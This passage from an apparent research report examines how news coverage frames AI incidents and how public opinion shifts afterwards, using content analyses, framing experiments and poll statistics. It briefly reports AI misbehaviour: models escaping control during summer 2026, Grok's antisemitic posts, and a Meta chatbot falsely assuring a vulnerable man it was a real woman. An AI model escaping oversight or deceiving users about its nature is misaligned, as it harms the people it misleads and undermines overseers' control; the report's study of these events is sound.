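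However, their published prompts cast doubt on this explanation. They asked the models how each story represented AI, rather than how gloomy the story was. A story that represents AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for one removes much of the other, whatever made the newspaper negative. It is also unclear what the answers mean for the 4,000 articles in which AI was at most a side issue. The original 15-point gap does not depend on this adjustment.

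The articles labelled Chinese came from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, and China Daily, which is state-owned. Both are in English and may not resemble what most people in China read. An article with a cautionary moral did not necessarily criticize a developer, because the cautionary keywords included "trust", "transparency" and "security". An article that praised a company for its transparency could count as cautionary.

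### Which risks get covered, and where

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied the kinds of harm reporters write about. They collected 31,252 articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o found descriptions of harm in 12,385 of them and sorted the harms into seven categories. Its sorting was highly accurate on a sample the researchers had labelled by hand. The collection leaves out most paywalled articles because the software could not retrieve them.

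Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 45% of South African articles and 37% of American ones, but only 25% of Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, appeared in 31% of American articles, the lowest share, and 39% of Australian ones, the highest. The category that includes unsafe use of AI and excessive reliance on it received the least coverage in all six countries, appearing in 9% of articles overall. Harm to people who confide in chatbots would mostly belong in this category. The sample ends before the Grok and Meta stories of 2025, so the category's share has probably grown.

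Within the United States, Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by political leaning, using the ratings of a website called Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Harm covered, share of articles | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental | 37% | 26% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

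As the third row shows, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets both covered discrimination, but they focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman whom a facial recognition system had misidentified. An incident could therefore damage a developer's reputation with one side's readers while the other side's readers hear little about it. The right-leaning figures are less certain because those outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles.

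Content analyses like these can show which harms, culprits and remedies appear in the news, how often, and how the pattern differs between outlets or changes over time, but not how the coverage affects readers. Entman warned that a frame may be present in a text without influencing its audience, because people interpret what they read in light of their existing beliefs. North Americans are more nervous about AI than people in most other regions, and their newspapers are more cautionary about it, but this doesn't show that the newspapers made them nervous. Editors may be writing for readers who were already worried, or the same events may have alarmed both. People also choose their newspapers, so conservatives who worry about biased chatbots may have chosen one that reflects their concern.

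To separate these possibilities, researchers have to randomly assign what people read. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Most were ordinary surveys, and only 12% were survey experiments.

### Experiments on wording and tone

The wording of an accident report can affect how much readers blame the person involved. In one experiment, participants read about a woman who knocked over a candle while reaching for a napkin at dinner, setting the tablecloth on fire. Those who read that "she toppled the candle" held her more responsible for the damage than those who read that "the candle toppled". Other researchers have replicated the result. If it carries over to AI, articles that make the chatbot the subject of the sentence should lead readers to blame the chatbot more and perhaps its developer less.

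In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested whether describing an AI as an agent changes how people assign responsibility for harm. They had 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous cure for the common cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" and acted on "what it knew" about patients. The other version described it as a product that a company had designed, using the company's data. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

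On average, the wording made almost no difference. Students' blame ratings for the company averaged 72 when the AI was described as the actor and 69 when it was described as a tool. Their ratings for the AI averaged 50 and 49, respectively. Petersen and Almor nevertheless report that students blamed the company less when the AI was the actor, although the averages lean slightly the other way. Their result comes from a statistical model that suits such lopsided ratings better than averages do. But the model also allowed the effect of wording to vary with a student's experience of AI, so its estimate for wording alone may not describe the typical student. Relying on this finding would be unwise until a study with a larger sample repeats it.

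There is somewhat better evidence that wording affects how much people blame the AI itself. Students with little experience of AI held Dr. A.I. more responsible when the wording made it the actor. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* describes a similar result for credit. Participants gave an AI system more responsibility for an artwork when they read about it as an artist rather than an artist's tool.

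In both versions of the Dr. A.I. story, the students held the company most responsible by a wide margin. Both versions ended with the patients' families preparing to sue the company, which may have led the students to blame it regardless of how the earlier sentences were worded. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which did not vary news framing, also judged the developer more blameworthy than the user or the AI.

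A larger experiment examined the tone of news articles instead of blame. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,150 people in Germany a short invented newspaper article about robots that work alongside factory staff. The articles concerned safety, job security or workers' autonomy, and half were positive and half negative. Tone affected how risky, beneficial and valuable participants considered such robots, and how they weighed risk against benefit. Readers of the negative articles who saw a lot of risk gave the benefits less weight, whereas readers of the positive articles judged the two separately.

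Brauner and colleagues questioned participants immediately after they read an article, so the results reflect first impressions. The articles described a technology in general rather than a particular failure. Neither Brauner and colleagues nor Petersen and Almor asked participants whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, so these experiments do not show whether framing an incident as a company's fault increases support for regulation.

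### Grok's posts and Meta's rules

News coverage can treat a chatbot as the actor instead of the company that developed it. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", NBC News ran the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts." Grok had not apologised; its developer, xAI, had written the statement. The media critique *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* called the headline journalistic malpractice and argued that it spared Elon Musk questions about the company's engineering, safety procedures and values.

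In August, Reuters published extracts from more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. The company confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistakes and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

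Entman's four functions make it easier to compare the two.

| | NBC's headline about Grok | Reuters' story about Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Antisemitic posts | Rules that let chatbots flirt with children |
| Cause | Grok | Meta employees who wrote and approved the rules |
| Moral judgement | The culprit is sorry | The company accepted something shocking |
| Remedy | An apology | Different rules, and perhaps an investigation |

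People disagreed about who was to blame for the Grok posts. Musk partly blamed users, much as Microsoft had done with Tay, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologised and said that the update behind the posts was separate from the underlying language model. Many others blamed Musk. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content because it insulted the country's president, and the Polish government said it would complain to the European Commission. Yet within a week of the posts, the American defence department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for three competitors.

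Almost all the blame in the Meta case fell on Meta. Republican senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the report, and Democrats also condemned the company. Later in August, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. By the end of the month, Meta had said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers.

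The stronger response to the Meta case can't be credited to the framing, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. Danger to children alarms people across the political spectrum, and Meta had a long record of controversy over young users. Most importantly, Reuters had documents in which Meta's staff had written down their decision. Reporters could have framed the Grok episode as a corporate decision from the first day, but they would have had to infer what xAI's staff had decided. Any benefit xAI got from NBC's wording was also short-lived, since governments confronted the company again in early 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had produced.

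The Meta coverage also doesn't fit neatly into Iyengar's two categories. On the same day, Reuters told the story of Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old who died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman. On its own, that story might have led some readers to blame Wongbandue or his family. Alongside an account of Meta's rules, it presented him as a victim of a broader failing.

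People in the AI industry also disagree about whether a chatbot is a tool or an actor. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. People described AI as anything from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind", and professionals used these descriptions partly to work out who was responsible for AI's effects. A reporter who writes that Grok apologised may simply be using the language of the people who build chatbots.

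### The dispute over AI panic

Some critics think the press has made people too afraid of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, has long argued that reporters pass on predictions of catastrophe without enough scrutiny of the people who make them. Goertzel made a similar complaint when he said campaigners had hacked the media in the Coxon affair. News organisations may also have their own interests. They compete with chatbots for readers, and The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles.

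The content analyses only partly support this view. North American coverage is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but Piper and Pearman estimate that about two-thirds of the region's AI articles were neutral or positive. Older coverage was more positive. Of the Austrian articles that Brantner and Saurwein studied, 44% were positive about automation and 17% were negative. They also cite an analysis of The New York Times in which optimism about AI outweighed pessimism throughout the 30 years to 2015. None of these figures covers 2026, when there was much more cause for alarm.

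Other critics think reporters are too close to the industry. In 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that British coverage of AI relied heavily on business topics and on sources with ties to industry. According to Brantner and Saurwein's summary of the study, this coverage portrayed AI as a competent solution to a range of public problems, with little acknowledgement of the debate about its effects. A later study of American newspapers found that companies such as Google and Facebook dominated the discussion, while ordinary citizens and activists opposed to AI were missing.

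Both complaints can be right, because frightening stories often come from industry sources too. Hubinger's warning came from inside Anthropic. An article's tone therefore reveals little about whose interests it serves. The Austrian study did record who was speaking. Business people made 96 of the 296 claims about responsibility, scientists made 91, and individuals speaking only for themselves, such as consumers and parents, made four.

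## How fast opinion moves after an incident, and how long the change lasts

The experiments on news stories measured what people thought a few minutes after they read an invented article. It is harder to find out whether a real incident changes a whole country's views, because researchers need to know what people thought before it happened. Incidents come without warning, so there is often no earlier survey to compare with. A poll taken only afterwards can show how worried people are, but not how much more worried they have become.

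### Tracing a change to an event

Pollsters usually measure changes in opinion with tracking polls, which put the same question to comparable samples at intervals. If 40% of people are worried before an incident and 50% after it, the incident could explain the rise, but so could anything else that happened between the two polls, and the interval can be long. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI are single snapshots. Even the two YouGov series it follows, on whether workers fear automation and whether robots will surpass human intelligence, come out only twice a year. A rise between January and July could be due to an accident in February, a round of layoffs in April or a gradual change of mood.

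The shorter the interval between two measurements of opinion, the fewer other events could explain a change. When an event happens partway through a survey, researchers can compare people who answered just before it with those who answered just after. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2020) sets out the logic of this approach, called the unexpected-event design. Its example is the European Social Survey, whose interviewers were working in France in January 2015 when gunmen attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo. People who answered after the attack were more satisfied with the French government than those who answered before it.

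Comparing people interviewed before and after an incident is fair only if the interview date is unrelated to people's opinions, which is often not the case. Interviewers tend to reach retired people in the first few days and busy people later, so the "after" group may be younger and hold different views anyway. Researchers can check whether the two groups match on age, education and region, and adjust for differences, but not for those the survey never recorded. The comparison also requires that nothing else changed opinion in the same few days. A big event usually sets off speeches, protests and further news, so the estimate includes their effects too. Because most surveys end within weeks, the design is much better at showing how quickly opinion moves than how long the change lasts.

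Another option is to compare people affected by an incident with similar people who were not. Suppose worry about AI rises by eight points in a country where an incident dominated the news, and by five points in a similar country where few people heard about it. Researchers would attribute the three-point difference to the incident, assuming that opinion in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel. This comparison is difficult for the largest AI stories because it is hard to find anyone who missed the news. Coxon's resignation, for example, was reported in Greece and Britain as well as the United States.

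Pollsters can also interview the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in February or March (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). A panel like this shows who changed their mind and avoids chance differences between samples. But people who know they will be asked about AI every few months may start paying more attention to it than other people do.

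### Sampling error in a change between two polls

Two polls will usually give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind, because they question different people. For a single poll, the margin of error at the customary 95% level is:

margin = 1.96 × √(D × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer, n is the number of people interviewed, and D is the design effect, which accounts for weighting. If a sample has too few young men, for example, the pollster counts each of them more heavily, which makes the results less stable. The Annenberg survey had a design effect of 1.67, so its 1,320 interviews were about as precise as 790 unweighted ones, and its margin of error was 3.48 points.

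A change between two polls has a larger margin than either poll alone, because both contain error. If the separate margins are m₁ and m₂, the margin for the change is:

√(m₁² + m₂²)

The margin of error for a change between two equally precise polls is about 1.4 times the margin for each poll. News reports often compare the change with the margin for one poll, which makes too many changes look real.

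Quinnipiac University has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, includes the first two results. Its later report of the same name, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes the third and was published on 30 September, after weeks of alarming news.

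| Effect of AI on daily life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults for the March poll and reported a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, including the design effect. Without weighting, the margin would have been 2.6 points, so the design effect must have been about 1.6. If the other two polls were about as precise, the margin for a change between any two of the polls is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points.

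The rise of 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026 is more than twice that margin, so it is almost certainly real. The two-point fall by September is well within the margin, so the true change over those six months could have been anything from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three.

Neither conclusion depends much on the exact size of the other samples. Chance could plausibly explain the rise only if the April 2025 poll had a margin of error above ten points, equivalent to fewer than 100 unweighted interviews. A two-point change would be smaller than the March poll's margin of error even if Quinnipiac had interviewed every adult in the country in September.

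So the measurable change came before the alarming news. The "harm" share rose by 11 points, while the "no opinion" share fell by seven and the "good" share by four. These are net figures, and some people may have moved in other directions, but the pattern suggests that more of the change came from people forming an opinion than from people turning against AI. Over the same period, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

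The September figure is weaker evidence that the news had no effect. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and someone who has just read that superintelligence might kill everyone could still find a chatbot useful. The six-month gap could also hide a summer dip in opinion that had recovered by September. But the figure makes it unlikely that the number of people who expect AI to make their own lives worse rose sharply and stayed high.

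Opinion of AI worsened similarly slowly in an earlier period. According to YouGov (2025), the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. The June survey had a margin of error of about four points. If the others were similar, the margin for a change between two surveys was about 5.7 points, so the individual steps are hard to distinguish from chance, but the total rise of 13 points is not. A single incident would be more likely to cause one jump, followed by a plateau or a decline.

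### The polls of September 2026

Pollsters asked about the danger of AI soon after Coxon's post on 8 September, but most of their results can't be compared with earlier ones because none exist.

| Poll | Interviews | Result | Earlier reading with the same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | None cited |
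| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% think AI is developing too fast | None cited |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | None cited |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 53% expect more harm than good in daily life | April 2025 and March 2026 |
| YouGov, United States | Published in September | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 |

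Politico's poll was among the first. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Public First questioned 2,064 adults online, starting five days after the resignation. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. The article described this as "growing public concern", but a single poll can't show whether concern had grown.

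The AP-NORC poll, run by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, looks less precise than Public First's mainly because its margin of error allows for weighting. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gave the AP-NORC margin as 2.9 points for a sample of 2,140, which implies a design effect of nearly 1.9. Public First's margin was 2.2 points for a slightly smaller sample of 2,064, which is what the formula gives with no design effect.

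Other pollsters' results are not a sound substitute for the missing earlier readings, and they point in opposite directions. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Compared with AP-NORC's 64%, that would suggest that Americans became less worried after a summer of escaped models and a prominent warning of extinction. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) reported that most Americans did not see AI as an existential threat. Compared with Politico's 63%, that would suggest a sharp rise in alarm, but people agree much more readily to "moderate risk" than to "existential threat". As for the first comparison, only 2% of YouGov's respondents thought AI was moving too slowly, against 8% of AP-NORC's, which suggests that the two polls differed in more than their dates.

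Wording also affects how many people appear to want AI development halted. When Public First offered a choice between pausing because AI is "good enough" and carrying on for its benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four answers, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026, published by 18 September) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

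Public support for more caution is less in doubt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse. These majorities are too large to be explained by question wording alone, but they may have been nearly as large in August.

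YouGov reported rising concern about AI in both Britain and the United States. On 10 September, two days after the resignation, it asked Britons *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life is realistic or unrealistic?* (2026). YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology. In the United States, YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" based on a poll from 18 to 21 September. In that poll, 45% of independents called the risks of AI very serious, a share between those of Democrats and Republicans.

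These reports don't necessarily contradict Quinnipiac's flat result, because warnings about extinction may well make people think AI is more dangerous without changing what they expect it to do to their daily lives. But if the previous reading dates from the spring, the rise by late September could be due to Coxon's post, Altman's warning, the summer's escaped models or all three.

### Concern about human extinction since 2023

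Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will wipe out humanity, and their answers are the best check on the effect of warnings. The table combines those who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Interviews | Concerned | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | Not given |
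| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

YouGov took the first reading only weeks after an open letter demanded a pause in AI development. Hinton left Google in May, and later that month hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Three days later, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) recorded the next reading, 43%. Concern had not visibly increased since the first reading, despite some of the most famous warnings in the field's history.

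By late 2024, concern had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, a trade publication for marketers. That seven-point drop in a year is larger than sampling error should produce with samples of this size. It fits the impression that people began to use AI for ordinary tasks and stopped talking about the apocalypse. If the warnings of spring 2023 had raised concern, most of the effect may have lasted no more than 20 months, though it is impossible to know how much they raised it without a reading from before the open letter.

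The recovery to 43% came between March and June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned. The six-point rise is only just outside the margin of error for a change, so its exact timing is uncertain, but it is another reason not to assume that the extinction debate was dormant until September 2026. In early 2026, YouGov also asked about "a technology" rather than AI, and found that 41% were concerned that one would end the human race. Anyone who fears that AI will do this should logically fear that a technology will, so the figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. It is close enough to the previous summer's 43% to suggest that not much had changed.

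The national average hides a large change among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. Subgroups have larger margins of error than whole samples, but even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin for a change would be about ten points, and the rise was 19. If liberals are a little over a quarter of American adults, their change alone would add about five points to the national figure.

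Only liberals became more concerned, though conservatives had experienced the same model escapes and seen many of the same headlines. The most likely explanation is that people rely on politicians they trust to help them interpret the news. Donald Trump has played down the danger and promoted AI as an economic priority, so conservatives who hear about an incident also hear that the president isn't worried. The gap was already opening before the autumn. In the early 2026 question about technology in general, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

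It is unclear how much of the liberal increase followed Coxon's post. YouGov may have finished its interviews before 8 September, and the comparison with 2023 covers three years. Many conservatives are also concerned about AI. Labow reports that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats, and 44% of Trump voters in the Politico poll wanted a pause.

### The Tempe crash and fear of self-driving cars

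Self-driving cars offer a better test, because a pollster asked the same relevant question a few months before a well-known accident and a few weeks after it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone. Federal investigators later found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Police released video of the crash within days, and Uber suspended its road tests across North America.

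AAA, the American motoring association, had been asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the crash | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2021 | 54% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024 | 66% |
| Early 2025 | 61% |

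In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose by ten points between late 2017 and April 2018, the month after a fatal Uber crash. Each survey sampled about 1,000 people, so the margin of error for the change is five or six points and the rise is probably real. Millennials reacted most, with the share rising from 49% to 64%. The change lasted for a while, and ten months after the crash the overall figure had fallen by only two points, well within sampling error.

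The Uber crash that killed Herzberg is the clearest example of an AI incident that seems to have changed opinion quickly, but it may not account for the whole change. Five days later, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a barrier on a California highway, killing its driver. AAA's April survey came after both crashes, so it can't separate their effects. The distinction would matter a great deal to Uber, but it may not matter much for a question about self-driving technology in general.

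The late 2017 reading is also suspiciously low. Every other survey from 2016 to 2019 found that between 71% and 78% of drivers were afraid. If the 63% was partly a fluke, some of the rise would have happened without the crash, because the next sample was more typical. But a fall of 15 points from early 2017 is too large to be only chance, so some drivers had probably become less afraid during that year. On that reading, the crash reversed most of a recent decline in fear rather than pushing fear to a new high.

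The later figures are harder to compare with the earlier ones because by 2021 AAA let drivers say they were unsure, and 32% did. Some of them would presumably have said they were afraid if offered only two choices, so the new option probably explains much of the fall from 71% to 54%. The figures from 2021 on are more comparable with one another, and they do not follow accidents in any obvious way. Fear rose 13 points between early 2022 and early 2023, though no crash in that period was as notorious as the one in Tempe.

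In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company stopped operating driverless cars nationwide. Yet AAA's next survey, early in 2024, found 66% of drivers afraid of self-driving cars, two points fewer than the year before. Fear may already have been too high to rise much, or it may have risen in the autumn and faded by January. Either way, looking only at Tempe would lead us to overestimate how reliably a serious accident changes the annual figure.

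### Three Mile Island as a longer comparison

Nuclear power has a much longer history of accidents and polls than AI. The Three Mile Island accident happened on 28 March 1979, 12 days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. Polls by CBS News and The New York Times found that 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in July 1977 and 46% did in April 1979. Support may have been declining before the accident, so the 23-point fall probably exaggerates its effect. In Gallup polls, the share who wanted to cut back operations until stricter rules were in force rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% just after the accident, then fell to 55% by January 1980. Some of the change therefore disappeared within a year, but much of it did not. In the CBS series, approval of new plants fell to 34% in 1986, after the far worse accident at Chernobyl, recovered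 to 57% by 2008, and fell to 43% after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Three Mile Island seems to have had both a temporary and a lasting effect, but the later accidents make it impossible to say how long the lasting effect would have continued by itself.

### AI in general, particular companies and political priorities

Most of this evidence concerns attitudes to a technology. Attitudes to AI in general have become more negative, but usually over months or years rather than in the days after an incident. The largest shift in responses to Pew's question about concern and excitement came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT had been released at the end of November 2022, so the main change in those months was that people could see and use the technology. The figure was 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Pew Research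 Center (2026) also found that excitement had fallen since 2021 in every age group.

Pew's results stayed flat from 2025 to 2026, which looks inconsistent with Quinnipiac's 11-point rise over roughly the same period. The different answer options may explain part of the discrepancy. Pew offers a middle answer that ambivalent people can keep choosing. Quinnipiac doesn't, and many people who would have given no opinion in 2025 seem to have chosen harm by 2026.

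Much less is known about how an incident affects attitudes to the company that caused it. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles, not about Uber. In September, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies as a group, but it cited no earlier figure for comparison. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, though that question covered every business that uses AI, not only developers.

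No public poll seems to have used the same question to measure opinion of a named AI developer shortly before and after an incident. Private data may exist. YouGov, for example, sells a service called BrandIndex that tracks the reputation of brands every day on 16 measures. Daily scores for Anthropic and OpenAI from August to October 2026 would show whether Coxon's accusations hurt one company, both or neither.

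It isn't obvious whether Anthropic's reputation should have improved or worsened. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone who believes the warnings might respect a company whose staff speak openly, or might be appalled that it keeps building what they warn about. General questions about AI can't distinguish these reactions, and a company can't tell from a five-point rise in national concern whether its own customers are upset.

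Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely rank it among their most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters surveyed, did not put AI in their top two.

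Jain's title is a little unfair to the respondents. When asked for their top issues, they may have thought of problems a government could address soon, such as prices, or they may have called extinction "likely" without much thought. Still, the result shows that a politician can learn little from one frightening survey answer about what will decide someone's vote.

That survey came before the events of the summer, so it provides a baseline for salience but doesn't measure change. The September polls don't measure it either. Labow reports that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, but AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI, not how AI compared with inflation or health care. A voter could call human control of AI extremely important and still not consider it when voting.

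## Why people blame the developer

Psychologists have run experiments on whom people hold responsible when AI causes harm, which general polls about AI don't show. They usually give people a short story about a mistake and vary who or what made it. Several of these experiments found that people are less outraged by a machine's mistake than by a person's. Yet real companies face intense anger, as Meta did over its chatbot rules.

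People are lenient toward machines, most likely because they see no bad motive in them. That leniency does little to protect a company once people find a bad motive among its staff.

### Outrage at a biased algorithm

The best-known evidence of leniency comes from *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, in which Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies about hiring, inspired by a real Amazon recruitment tool. In the main story, an audit finds that a technology company called AeonTech hires almost no women because they get lower ratings than men in the first stage of screening. Some participants read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did.

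Among 770 Americans, outrage at discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when a person was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to medium. Participants also saw less prejudice in the algorithm (59) than in the person (75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The first 240 participants showed no significant effect, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. Adding people after looking at the data makes a false positive more likely, but the result survived a statistical correction and five further studies found the same pattern. In the largest of those, with about 1,500 people in Britain, the gap was only 0.26 standard deviations. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and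 Ferguson (2022) found the reverse across four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a person who did the same thing.

Outrage at an act also differs from outrage at a company. In another of the hiring studies, 458 people rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after learning about the discrimination.

| Outrage at AeonTech, out of 100 | Algorithm screens applicants | Person screens applicants |
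|---|---|---|
| Before the discrimination comes out | 24 | 11 |
| Afterwards | 65 | 60 |
| Increase | 41 | 49 |

The discrimination increased outrage less when an algorithm was responsible, but people were already annoyed with AeonTech for using one. The final five-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the company ended up no better off. When 211 other participants compared two companies side by side, they judged the one with the biased algorithm slightly less negatively (54) than the one with the biased specialist (60). They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm favoured women.

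Leniency might matter more in court. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that female applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. The men's agreement that the company was liable averaged 67 when a person had screened the applications and 49 when an algorithm had. The researchers deliberately recruited only men, so women might judge differently. American law also allows some claims over hiring practices that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the motive. An algorithm's apparent lack of motive should help a company less in those cases.

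In one study, 783 people imagined that the discrimination had happened at Amazon, and what they knew about the algorithm's developer changed how they judged the same harm. Outrage on a seven-point scale averaged 5.85 for a biased person and 5.52 for an algorithm of unknown origin. Some participants learned that an outside company, Beyond Computers, had built the algorithm. Their outrage averaged 5.83 when the company had a reputation for treating women badly, about the same as for a biased person, and 4.96 when women ran it and it paid both sexes equally. Participants may have thought that sexist programmers write sexist software, or they may simply have disliked the company with the bad reputation.

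Ignorance of technology does not seem to explain the leniency toward the algorithm. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed more leniency.

### When a brand's algorithm fails

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, tested whether people judge a brand less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, makes the mistake. In one study, 157 Americans read that an electronics company had run a Covid-19 fundraising campaign with the slogan "Destroy the Chinese Virus". They could then donate part of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through the company. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In another study, 251 people read about a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles with a cruise control fault. They thought slightly better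 of the brand when an algorithm had caused the fault than when employees had. They considered the algorithm less capable of thought and intention, and therefore less responsible.

The advantage was fragile. Four experiments changed one detail of the story, and each time the algorithm's advantage disappeared or reversed.

| Story | Opinion after an algorithm's error | Opinion after a person's error |
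|---|---|---|
| Investment program loses clients' money | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| The same program, named "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Twitter shows users offensive posts | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| The same, with a machine-learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University misuses Asian American applicants' test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University underrates their personalities | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Clothing stylist picks unsuitable items alone | 3.82 | 3.37 |
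| Clothing stylist picks them with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

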